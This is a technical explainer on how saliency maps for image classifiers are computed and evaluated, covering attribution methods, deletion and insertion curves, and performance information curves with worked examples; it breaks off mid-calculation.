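# Evaluating saliency maps for image classifiers: performance information curves, axioms and sanity checks

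## What a saliency map is and what it means for one to be faithful

A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered to a neural network's output. It gives every pixel or region a score, also called an attribution, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the image. (In the study of human vision, the same term means a map of where people look first.) Engineers use saliency maps to debug networks and to look for bias in training data. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) computed maps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, so that specialists could judge how far to trust a grade. These uses depend on the map correctly showing what mattered to the network, which is much harder to check than the map is to produce.

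### The classifier and its outputs

An image classifier is a function that takes an image x and returns a list of scores, one per class. The image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and accuracy is the share of test images on which the prediction matches the label. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made the first saliency maps of this kind using a network that had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million labelled photographs and had an accuracy of about 60%.

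Raw scores can be any number, so classifiers usually end with a step called softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

Pₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

Here Sₖ is the score of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph scores of 5 for wolf, 3 for husky and 0 for cat. Softmax makes the wolf probability about 88%. If a change to the photograph lowers the husky score to 1 without changing the other two, the wolf probability rises to about 98%. A class's probability can therefore change because another class's score changed. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores for this reason when they generated images typical of a class. Anyone who tests a saliency map by watching the output change must also choose between raw scores and probabilities.

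The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that number alone changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all the slopes in a single backward pass.

Slopes describe the effect of tiny changes in a pixel, but to measure what the pixel's presence contributes, we need a way to represent its absence. A baseline is a reference input, such as a black or blurred image, that does this by standing for no information. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people assign blame this way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition, they use a black image, and they advise developers to check that the network gives the baseline a score near zero.

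### The attribution methods

The simplest method uses the gradient as the map. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from a linear classifier, in which the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For colour images, they assigned each pixel the largest absolute gradient value among its three channels.

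Slopes mislead where the score has levelled off. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network with two inputs, whose output equals their sum until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, both slopes are zero, so the gradient map is blank, even though the output would be 0 if both inputs were 0. This problem, called saturation, motivated several of the later methods.

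Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the pixel. In a linear model the products are exactly the terms that add up to the score, apart from any constant. In other networks they estimate how much the score would drop if the pixel were set to zero, so the method implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. It doesn't fix saturation, because a slope of zero still gives a product of zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) notes that if black has the value 0, the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. The multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into the map when the slopes contain no edges.

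Guided backpropagation changes how the signal passes backward through ReLUs, the units in most image networks that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU whose input was negative on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation, described by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) in *Striving for Simplicity*, also blocks any signal that is negative on the backward pass. The resulting pictures are sharp, but they no longer show a true gradient and can miss pixels that count against the class.

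*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes its map from the last convolutional layer instead of from the pixels. That layer holds small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get one weight per map, adds the maps up with those weights, and sets negative totals to zero. For VGG-16, a standard network, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. When enlarged to the size of the photograph, this grid can show where a dog is but is usually too coarse to show a whisker. Multiplying the enlarged grid by the guided backpropagation map gives a more detailed map, called Guided Grad-CAM.

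Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and redistributes it backward through the network, keeping the total the same at every layer. In the basic rule, each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed on the forward pass. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and noted that conserving the total does not determine a unique map. They give a rule that conserves the total but assigns every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against the prediction. LRP is therefore a family of methods. According to Shrikumar and colleagues, its original rules equal gradient times input up to a scaling factor, apart from adjustments for numerical stability.

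Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT to address saturation. It runs the network on the image and on a baseline, records how much each unit's activation differs between the two runs, and passes those differences back so that the inputs' shares add up to the total difference in output. With a baseline of zeros, each input of the saturated network above gets 0.5.

SmoothGrad is an add-on to other saliency methods. Smilkov and colleagues found that the slope at a single pixel can differ greatly between two images that look the same to a person. They therefore add random noise to the photograph, compute a map, repeat this many times and average the maps. On the Inception network, noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking results, and averaging more than 50 maps made little visible difference.

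### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG), the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, also deals with saturation, using ordinary gradients throughout. The attribution of input number i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the output to explain, such as the probability of the top class. The image is x and the baseline is x′. The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a blend of the two that moves in a straight line from the baseline at α = 0 to the image at α = 1. With a black baseline, the blends are the same photograph at increasing brightness. The fraction inside the integral is the slope of F with respect to input i at one blend, and the integral averages that slope over the line. The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the difference between the input's actual value and its baseline value.

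Multiplying the average slope by the distance gives the input's share of the total rise in output. The shares add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the saturated network, both slopes are 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 1, so each input's share is 0.5, as with DeepLIFT.

In practice, programs replace the integral with a sum over evenly spaced blends. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly the right total. Because of the factor in front of the integral, a pixel that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero, so the black ball stays dark under a black baseline here too. XRAI, a later method, adds up IG attributions over whole regions of the image.

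### Faithfulness, plausibility and location

A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network's output depends on. Papers differ on what the map should match. Selvaraju and colleagues refer to the function the model learned. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, refer to the model's reasoning process, and then ask what such a process is and how anyone could compare two of them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, choose the model's behaviour for a particular input, which anyone with access to the network can observe.

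A saliency map is plausible if people find it convincing, which is different from being faithful. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, regardless of the animal. When this classifier labels a husky on snow as a wolf, a map that highlights the dog's eyes and ears would convince most viewers but would be wrong about the classifier. A faithful map may instead highlight the snow and ignore the dog.

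Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The explanations came from LIME, their own method, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image. Before seeing the explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. The sample is small, and everyone saw the explanations second, but the result illustrates why a map can be useful even if it is ugly.

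A saliency map's overlap with the labelled object is a popular measure of its quality, but an unreliable measure of its faithfulness. A perfectly faithful map of the husky photograph would score close to zero against a box drawn around the dog. A faithful map can also mark pixels outside the object when the network is not defective. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where IG also marks some of the leaf, which may be good evidence for a butterfly. Gradient maps do carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues expected salient pixels to fall on the object, and they entered their gradient maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects. The maps' error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained only on image labels.

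Selvaraju and colleagues found a less contrived version of the snow problem in a network they trained to separate doctors from nurses. They used 250 images of each from a search engine, and the network reached only 82% accuracy on test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctor images showed men while 93% of the nurse images showed women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network, which then reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The improvement supports the interpretation that the original network had used gender cues. It doesn't show that the maps were accurate pixel by pixel, since counting the men and women in the training images would have suggested the same fix.

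Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about language models, conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-made labels, since an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too, and labels encode what the model should have done. Nor does showing that explanations help people prove that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

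They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so the two will always disagree on some input. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

### Why there is usually no correct map

People can outline a dog in an image and check each other's outlines, but nobody can draw the true importance of each of 150,528 input numbers to a function with millions of learned weights. Smilkov and colleagues describe this difficulty when discussing noise in raw gradient maps, which are speckled with bright pixels that look random. The speckle may be an artefact of slopes that fluctuate at very small scales, as they conjecture, or the scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision. In the second case, smoothing them away makes the map prettier but less faithful. With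 no ground truth, they compared methods by eye, checking whether the highlights stayed on the object and whether they moved when the class changed.

Full knowledge of the function would not always help either. In the saturated network, both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. Neither input matters if we judge by setting one to 0, since the output doesn't change, but each matters completely if we judge by keeping it alone, since that preserves the whole output. IG and DeepLIFT split the credit evenly. These answers differ because they measure different things, not because some fact about the network is still unknown. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this holds for faithfulness in general. Requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't specify what people should take it to assert, and the same two maps can rank in opposite orders under different reasonable interpretations.

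Some researchers construct a reference map instead. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each image, recorded how much the class score changed, and used the resulting occlusion map as a standard of local faithfulness. Over 2,510 images, the map's rank correlation was 0.254 with Grad-CAM, 0.261 with Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 with guided backpropagation, where 1 means the same ordering. They concluded that Grad-CAM was the more faithful method. That ranking of the methods may well be right, but all three correlations are weak. The standard is also flawed, because covering one input at a time on the saturated network would produce a blank map.

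One exception is a linear model with an agreed baseline, where it is hard to dispute scoring each pixel by its weight times its difference from its baseline value. Researchers can also make a model depend on a known feature, as with the snow, and then check whether a method highlights it. Neither option gives a correct map for an ordinary photograph and an ordinary deep network.

### Three explanations for one bad result

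Without a reference, a tester has to judge a map by indirect evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that such evidence is ambiguous, because a bad result may come from the altered data, the network or the attribution method.

Suppose a tester who knows nothing about the training photographs computes a map for the husky, and the map highlights the snow. The classifier may depend on the snow, in which case the map is right and the classifier is flawed, or it may depend on the dog, in which case the attribution method has produced a wrong map. The tester paints the snow black and runs the classifier again, and the wolf score drops sharply. The score could have dropped because the snow mattered, but the black paint might also have caused the drop by itself. The training set contained no dogs standing on black cut-outs, and networks can behave erratically on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning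 inputs unlike those they trained on.

Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of ran into this confusion, but they don't prove that no test could avoid it. Comparing methods also helps more than the argument suggests, because when two methods are tested the same way on the same network, the network's quirks are common to both. The altered images still differ, because the pixels removed depend on the method, and one method may leave a stranger-looking picture than the other.

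Researchers have developed three kinds of test, which differ in what they alter. The first kind alters the image and keeps the network fixed. The tester removes or restores pixels in order of their saliency and records the class score or the accuracy at each step. This directly measures how much the network's output depends on those pixels, but it is also the approach most vulnerable to the black paint problem.

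Other tests alter the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace learned weights with random ones and recompute the map for the same photograph. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. This is a plausible concern because an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures that closely resemble some saliency maps. The test leaves the photograph intact, so it avoids giving the network strange inputs. However, a map that changes may still be unfaithful, since the maps before and after the change may both be wrong.

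Sundararajan and colleagues take the remaining approach, which is to state axioms that any attribution method should satisfy and prove which methods do. One axiom is that two networks with identical outputs on every input should receive identical maps. Proofs avoid the distortions that altered images or a flawed network can introduce into experiments. However, they acknowledge that IG is not the only method that satisfies their two main axioms, so the axioms can rule out a method but can't identify a single correct map.

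## Deletion and insertion curves

If a saliency map is faithful, replacing the pixels it marks as important should change the network's output more than replacing other pixels. Deletion and insertion curves turn this expectation into a number. To draw a deletion curve for one image, a tester takes these steps:

1. Rank the pixels, or small regions, from most to least salient.
2. Replace the first batch in the ranking with an uninformative value, such as grey.
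3. Run the network on the altered image and record its score for the class it originally predicted.
4. Replace the next batch as well, and repeat until no original pixels remain.

A deletion curve plots the score against the fraction of pixels replaced, and the area under the curve summarizes the result. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels, most salient first. A good map should have a small area under the deletion curve, because the score drops early, and a large area under the insertion curve, because the score rises early.

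### A four-region example

Suppose an image consists of four equal regions, and the network gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9. A map ranks the regions A, B, C, D. The table shows the probability as the regions disappear in that order and in the reverse order.

| Order of removal | None removed | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
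| D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and measures the area below them. For n equal steps with scores s₀ to sₙ, it gives

area = (1/n) × (s₀/2 + s₁ + … + sₙ₋₁ + sₙ/2)

The map's order gives an area of ¼ × (0.45 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.275, and the reverse order gives 0.725. Researchers call these orders MoRF (most relevant first) and LeRF (least relevant first). A low MoRF area and a high LeRF area both indicate a better map.

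Deleting in the reverse order also gives the insertion curve. Removing D, C and B leaves only A, which produces the same image as restoring A to a blank one. The insertion scores are therefore 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the area is again 0.725. LeRF deletion and insertion are the same test run in opposite directions, as long as both use the same replacement for missing pixels.

### From pixel flipping to RISE

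Bach and colleagues, who developed LRP, worked with black-and-white images of handwritten digits, where they could remove a pixel by flipping it to the other colour. In this test, called pixel flipping, the score for the digit fell quickly when they flipped the most relevant pixels and more slowly for pixels with relevance near zero.

A colour pixel has no opposite, so photographs need a more general kind of removal. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour images with a method they call region perturbation, which replaces a small region at each step. Let x⁽⁰⁾ be the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ the image after k replacements in MoRF order, and f the score of the class. Their measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is

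AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

L is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over the test images. Each term is the drop in score after k replacements, so AOPC is the average drop, and higher is better. In the four-region example, the drops are 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives an AOPC of 0.58. Replacing the regions in reverse order gives 0.22.

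Samek and colleagues used the test to compare LRP with gradient maps and with deconvolution, an older method that sends the output back through a network built to undo the classifier's operations. On three large collections of photographs, LRP did best. They argue that a gradient shows which changes would make a picture look more or less like a car, while LRP shows what in the picture is evidence for a car. If so, LRP should have an advantage in a test that removes parts of the picture. The comparison was not independent, because some of the researchers had helped to develop LRP.

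*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the names deletion and insertion, along with a new attribution method, also called RISE. The method needs no access to the network's internals. It covers random parts of the image thousands of times, records the class probability each time, and scores each pixel by the average probability over the trials in which that pixel stayed visible. The deletion and insertion tests also measure class probability on partly obscured images.

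Petsiuk and colleagues replace missing pixels differently for the two curves. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, because pixels added to a plain canvas can form misleading shapes. A classifier might label an oval patch on grey as a balloon. For deletion, they fill removed pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both methods give the network unnatural inputs, a problem discussed in a later section.

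In the RISE paper's experiments, RISE matched or outperformed the other methods, including some that use the network's internals. For a photograph of a goldfish, RISE had a smaller area under the deletion curve than Grad-CAM and LIME.

A later experiment shows how much such results depend on a control. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, ran the official RISE code for both curves on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They added two maps that ignore the network: a random one and one that always marks the centre of the image. Some of their results for VGG-16 follow.

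| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| Centre of the image | 0.169 | 0.507 |
| Occlusion | 0.107 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.111 | 0.635 |
| RISE | 0.115 | 0.675 |
| WaFR (their own method) | 0.049 | 0.640 |

On deletion, the random map beat RISE, LIME and nine of the ten other existing methods tested, probably because isolated grey pixels scattered over a photograph disturb every part of it, while a compact grey patch leaves the rest intact. On insertion, the random map came last, as it should, and the centre map did far better, presumably because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Neither control uses any information about the network, so a good area under one curve is weak evidence of faithfulness unless the map also clearly beats controls like these.

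### Necessity and sufficiency

Deletion tests whether the marked pixels are necessary for the network to keep its score when the rest of the image is still there, while insertion tests whether they are sufficient to produce a high score with little else visible. Shanklin and colleagues make the same division, classifying AOPC as a test of dependence and insertion area as a test of retained support. A tester who picks one curve is therefore also choosing whether to read the map as showing necessary or sufficient pixels.

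The difference matters most when an image contains the same evidence twice. Suppose regions A and B each show a goldfish, and C and D show only water. One network gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9 if at least one fish is visible and 0.1 otherwise. A second network gives 0.9 only if both fish are visible. One saliency map ranks both fish above the water, and another ranks fish A first and fish B last.

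| Network | Map's ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fish is enough | A, B, C, D | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| One fish is enough | A, C, D, B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both fish needed | A, B, C, D | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both fish needed | A, C, D, B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the network needs only one fish, the map that puts B last has the best possible insertion area, because restoring A immediately returns the score to 0.9. It also has the worst possible deletion area, because the score stays at 0.9 until B is removed in the final step. When the network needs both fish, the same map has the best possible deletion area and the worst possible insertion area. The map that ranks both fish first has the best possible area in all four measurements, but a tester who used only one curve could miss its advantage.

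Some methods aim for only one of these properties. SEAMS, which Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) introduced in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the network's output. Given an image of a basket of strawberries, it tends to mark one or a few of them, while DAVE, a gradient-based method, marks them all. Trędowicz and colleagues consider the SEAMS result correct because one strawberry is enough for the network. That result shows which pixels are sufficient, but the network also responds to the unmarked strawberries.

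The two removal orders also produce different rankings of methods on ordinary photographs. Trędowicz and colleagues tested ten methods in both orders on ViT-B/16, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. They filled removed pixels with estimates based on neighbouring pixels. In MoRF order, LeGrad, a method designed for this type of network, tied for first and IG came sixth. In LeRF order, IG came first and LeGrad eighth.

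Part of IG's lead in LeRF order comes from its negative attributions. IG ranks pixels that count against the class lowest, and removing them first raises the class probability. This is a real property of IG maps, but a method that gives only positive scores cannot benefit from it.

### Choices that change the result

A tester therefore has to decide how to treat the sign of the attributions before ranking the pixels. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) rank each pixel by its largest absolute attribution across the three colour channels. Under that rule, pixels with strong evidence against a class rank near the top, and removing them can raise the deletion curve.

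Large steps can hide differences in how maps rank regions. If the tester in the four-region example removes two regions at a time, the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the area rises from 0.275 to 0.35. A map that ranked B above A would also get 0.35, because both regions disappear in the same step. Smaller steps distinguish the two maps but require more runs of the network.

The range of pixels over which the area is computed also matters. In LeRF order, most curves stay close to the original probability until few pixels are left, so much of the area is nearly the same for every map. Trędowicz and colleagues found that IG had a slightly larger area than SEAMS over the full range, 83.1 against 80.2. When they kept only the top 20% of pixels, the class probability was 80.2% with SEAMS and 75.3% with IG. With the top 10%, it was 74.2% with SEAMS and 51.0% with IG. SEAMS therefore looks much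 better if the tester wants a compact explanation, even though it scores slightly worse on the whole ranking.

Plotting class probabilities instead of raw scores (logits) changes the shape of the curve. Suppose a network has two classes, and each of four removals lowers the predicted class's logit by 2, from 8 to 0, while the other class's logit stays at 0. The logit curve is a straight line, but the probabilities are about 0.9997, 0.998, 0.98, 0.88 and 0.5, so the first two removals barely change the probability. Danese and colleagues, and Martino and Tschiatschek, compute maps for the logit on ImageNet photographs but plot probabilities, so their tests measure a different quantity from the one the maps explain.

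Normalisation rescales each curve, usually so that the original image scores 1 and the fully altered image scores 0. In the four-region example, this changes the MoRF area from 0.275 to about 0.219. For a single image, normalisation cannot change which map scores better, because every map is rescaled in the same way. It can change which map has the better average over many images, because it gives more weight to images with a smaller gap between the original and fully altered scores. For example, a difference of 0.02 between two maps' areas becomes 0.025 if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but becomes 0.1 if the probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

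Some researchers also clip the rescaled curve to between 0 and 1. Clipping hides any removal that raises the score above its starting value, and such a rise may mean that the map has marked the wrong pixels.

Studies differ in which images they include. Trędowicz and colleagues use only photographs that the network classifies correctly in their main deletion test. This gives the curves a clear meaning, since they all track the true class, but it leaves out the network's mistakes, which an engineer looking for a bug most needs to understand. Danese and colleagues track the predicted class on ImageNet, whether or not it is correct. For their deletion test on tissue slides, they use only slides with tumours that the network recognised.

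### Deletion in three papers from 2026

These choices have not settled into a standard. The table shows how three papers from 2026 carry out tests that they all call deletion.

| Paper | Removal order and steps | Replacement | Quantity plotted | Better area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trędowicz and colleagues, main test | Least salient first, 128 even levels up to 90% | Mean colour | Class probability | High |
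| Danese and colleagues, small images | Most salient first, 1% at a time | Constant value | Class probability | Low |
| Danese and colleagues, large images | Most salient first, logarithmic steps | Grey | Rescaled score, not clipped | Low |
| Martino and Tschiatschek | Most salient first | Blurred copy | Rescaled probability, clipped | Low |

Trędowicz and colleagues describe their main test as standard pixel deletion and cite the RISE paper for it, but RISE removes the most salient pixels first, while their test removes the least salient first. A higher area is therefore better in their test, and on ViT-B/16 SEAMS has the highest, 68.1, followed by DAVE with 61.9. Elsewhere in the same paper, deletion has its usual meaning and a lower area is better, so SEAMS's area of 0.257 on a smaller network is a good result.

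They also report an insertion test that uses the same mean-colour replacement, and they describe it as complementary. On ViT-B/16, it ranks the ten methods in almost the same order as the deletion test, with only two adjacent methods swapped. As in the four-region example, the two tests use essentially the same images in opposite directions, so this agreement adds little to the case for SEAMS. SEAMS should also do well on the insertion test because it searches for pixels that preserve the output, which is what the test measures. A later section covers the effect of optimising a map for its own test.

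Danese and colleagues changed the steps because their images are very large. The decisive evidence in such images can cover less than 0.01% of the area, so an ordinary step can remove all of it at once, and the curve then cannot show whether the map ranked it first. Their method, WaFR, searches for these small details by masking large squares of the image and subdividing only those that affect the score.

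In an image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels, a network might respond only to a square of 64 by 64. A step of 1% removes about 671,000 pixels, 164 times as many as the square contains. If one map ranks the square first and another ranks 600,000 background pixels above it, the first step removes the whole square under both maps, and their curves are practically the same.

Danese and colleagues instead space the steps logarithmically, from 2⁻¹⁸ of the image to the whole image, and measure the area under the curve on the same scale. In this example, the first step removes 256 pixels. If the score stays at 1 until the square is gone and then drops to 0, the better map has an area of about 0.22 and the worse one about 0.62.

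Half of the logarithmic scale covers only the first 0.2% of the pixels, so the result mostly reflects the top of the ranking. This suits a search for a tiny defect better than a photograph of a landscape. Since the curve is not clipped, areas can exceed 1. LIME scored 1.130 on photographs of industrial parts, which means that removing the pixels it ranked highest often raised the defect score. The random map scored 0.927 on the same photographs. For tissue slides with billions of pixels, Danese and colleagues use another version, which removes between 0.1% and 10% of the tissue patches and averages the tumour probability. All these versions count pixels or patches along the horizontal axis, whereas performance information curves use the compressed size of the image.

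Martino and Tschiatschek also cite RISE for their protocol, but they use a blurred copy of the image for deletion as well as insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues had decided against. FRInGe, the method Martino and Tschiatschek propose, is a variant of IG that follows a path towards an image for which the network has no preferred class. They compared it with ten existing methods, of which BlurIG did best on both curves. BlurIG adds up gradients while the image goes from blurred to sharp. On ResNet-18, it had an insertion area of 0.563, against 0.415 for ordinary IG and 0.492 for FRInGe. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that BlurIG may have benefited because its path resembles the blurring in the test. They did not repeat the comparison with a constant replacement, so we cannot tell from their results how much of BlurIG's lead comes from that resemblance.

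## Performance information curves

A performance information curve (PIC) is an insertion curve with a different horizontal axis. The tester again starts from a blurred photograph and restores the most salient pixels first, but measures progress by the amount of information in the picture instead of the number of sharp pixels. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) introduced these curves together with an attribution method of the same name, and used them to compare that method with others. The XRAI method marks whole regions, and the new axis was partly meant to stop such maps from scoring badly, so some of the method's success may come from the choice of axis.

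### From photographs to a curve

To draw a PIC for one attribution method and one network, a tester takes these steps:

1. Blur a photograph.
2. Choose a threshold, such as the most salient 5% of pixels, and copy those pixels from the original into the blurred version. The result is a bokeh image, named after the effect in photography where the subject is sharp and the background is not.
3. Compress the bokeh image with WebP, a file format that can store images without loss, and divide the file size by that of the original. The ratio is the information level.
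4. Run the network on the bokeh image and record its prediction and class probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other thresholds, and then repeat the whole process for every photograph in the dataset.
6. Sort all the bokeh images into bins by information level, and compute one performance figure for each bin.
7. Plot the figures against the information level and measure the area under the curve. A larger area is better.

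The 2019 paper doesn't specify the blur strength or the number of thresholds and bins. In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) used 25 thresholds, 100 bins and a Gaussian blur with a radius of 20 pixels. They used between 33,000 and 39,000 photographs per network, so each curve summarises more than 800,000 bokeh images.

Kapishnikov and colleagues start from a blurred image because a hard boundary between salient pixels and a blank mask can itself affect the network. An earlier test looked for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, but they also wanted to know which regions matter next. In a photograph of a husky on snow, they argue, the husky alone may be enough for the right answer, but an engineer would still want to know that the snow is next in importance. The ranking of pixels contains this information, but the curve is a poor test of it, because once the husky has restored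 the score, a map gets about the same area under the curve whether it ranks the snow second or last.

### The accuracy and softmax versions

Let x be the original photograph, b a bokeh image made from it, and z the compressed file size. The information level is

I(b) = z(b) / z(x)

The accuracy information curve (AIC) plots, for each bin, the share of bokeh images that the network classifies correctly. The softmax information curve (SIC) uses the probability P of the original label. For each bin B, it plots

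SIC(B) = median of P(b) / P(x) over all b in B

Kapishnikov and colleagues define SIC by the ratio and label their plotted curves as medians. Yang and colleagues and the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) also use the median.

Suppose a photograph takes up 50 kB and one bokeh image 12 kB, and the class probability falls from 0.8 on the original to 0.4 on the bokeh image. The information level is 12/50 = 0.24 and the SIC value is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the bokeh image contributes a value of 0.5 to the bin that contains 0.24. For AIC, the image counts as either right or wrong. A probability of 0.4 isn't enough to determine which, because another class could have a probability as high as 0.6.

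By this formula, the fully blurred photograph has an information level of 5/50 = 0.1, so its curve cannot start at zero. A tester can instead subtract the blurred size from the numerator and denominator, which gives (12 − 5)/(50 − 5), or about 0.16. For a single photograph, this stretches the axis in the same way for every map. Over a dataset, it also moves points between bins, because photographs with little detail keep a larger share of their file size when blurred. For example, if a photograph of a foggy beach is 10 kB when sharp and 5 kB when fully blurred, its 7.5 kB bokeh image moves from 0.75 to 0.5.

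The *Saliency Library* from PAIR, a research group at Google, includes an implementation of PICs and an example notebook. Areas from two programs are comparable only if both programs use the same blur, use the same formula for the information level, and treat dips in the curve the same way. Performance can fall as more pixels are restored, and a program that replaces each dip with the highest value so far gives a larger area than one that keeps the dips.

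Such settings may explain a large gap between published results. For IG with a black baseline on ResNet50-V2, Kapishnikov and colleagues report an AIC area of 0.527 and a SIC area of 0.515. Yang and colleagues report 0.162 and 0.077 for the same method, using the same network architecture and images from the same ImageNet validation set. Areas from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the method and the network are the same.

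The median makes SIC less sensitive to a minority of failures. If five bokeh images in a bin have ratios of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0, the median is 0.9, although the map failed on two of them. If the map fails on a third, the median drops to 0. SIC can therefore stay near zero over a range where AIC is rising. This is consistent with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose SIC areas for IG are all below the AIC areas.

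Sorting by information level also means that two maps may be compared on different photographs. Suppose one map's first bokeh image has an information level of 0.15 for an easy photograph and 0.35 for a hard one. The curve at 0.15 then reflects only the easy photograph. If another map's bokeh images of both photographs fall in the lower bin, its score there may be worse even if it does as well on each photograph. An ordinary insertion curve avoids this because every photograph contributes at every step. Yang and colleagues found that few bokeh images fell into the bins with the least information, which made the curves erratic at that end.

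Later papers don't always describe the curves the same way. *BEE* (2024), which proposes a method for choosing baselines, describes SIC as the area under a plot of entropy against information, whereas the original has the ratio of probabilities on the vertical axis.

### Why file size instead of a pixel count

Kapishnikov and colleagues argue against counting pixels, partly because pixels differ in how much they convey. A sketch of a cat is easier to recognise than a patch of fur with the same number of pixels, so a map that marks outlines can reveal most of a picture with few pixels. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable data are, would better reflect how much information the network receives. Because entropy can't be computed exactly for a photograph, they approximate it with the compressed file size.

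The second reason is that, according to Kapishnikov and colleagues, a pixel-count axis heavily penalizes coherent maps. A grainy map can spread its pixels over a large part of the image, while a map that marks a connected region reveals only that region. They thought this penalty was counterintuitive because cluttered pictures are harder for people to take in.

PAIR describes PIC as a "human independent metric", which is true in that nobody has to look at the maps. But the choice of axis is based partly on what people find easy to read, which needn't match what a network uses. If a network depends on scattered pixels, a faithful map of it will look cluttered.

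File size raises the cost of scattered pixels in a way we can estimate. A photograph of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels. If a map restores 10% of them at random positions, recording which ones takes about

50,176 × (−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9) ≈ 23,500 bits

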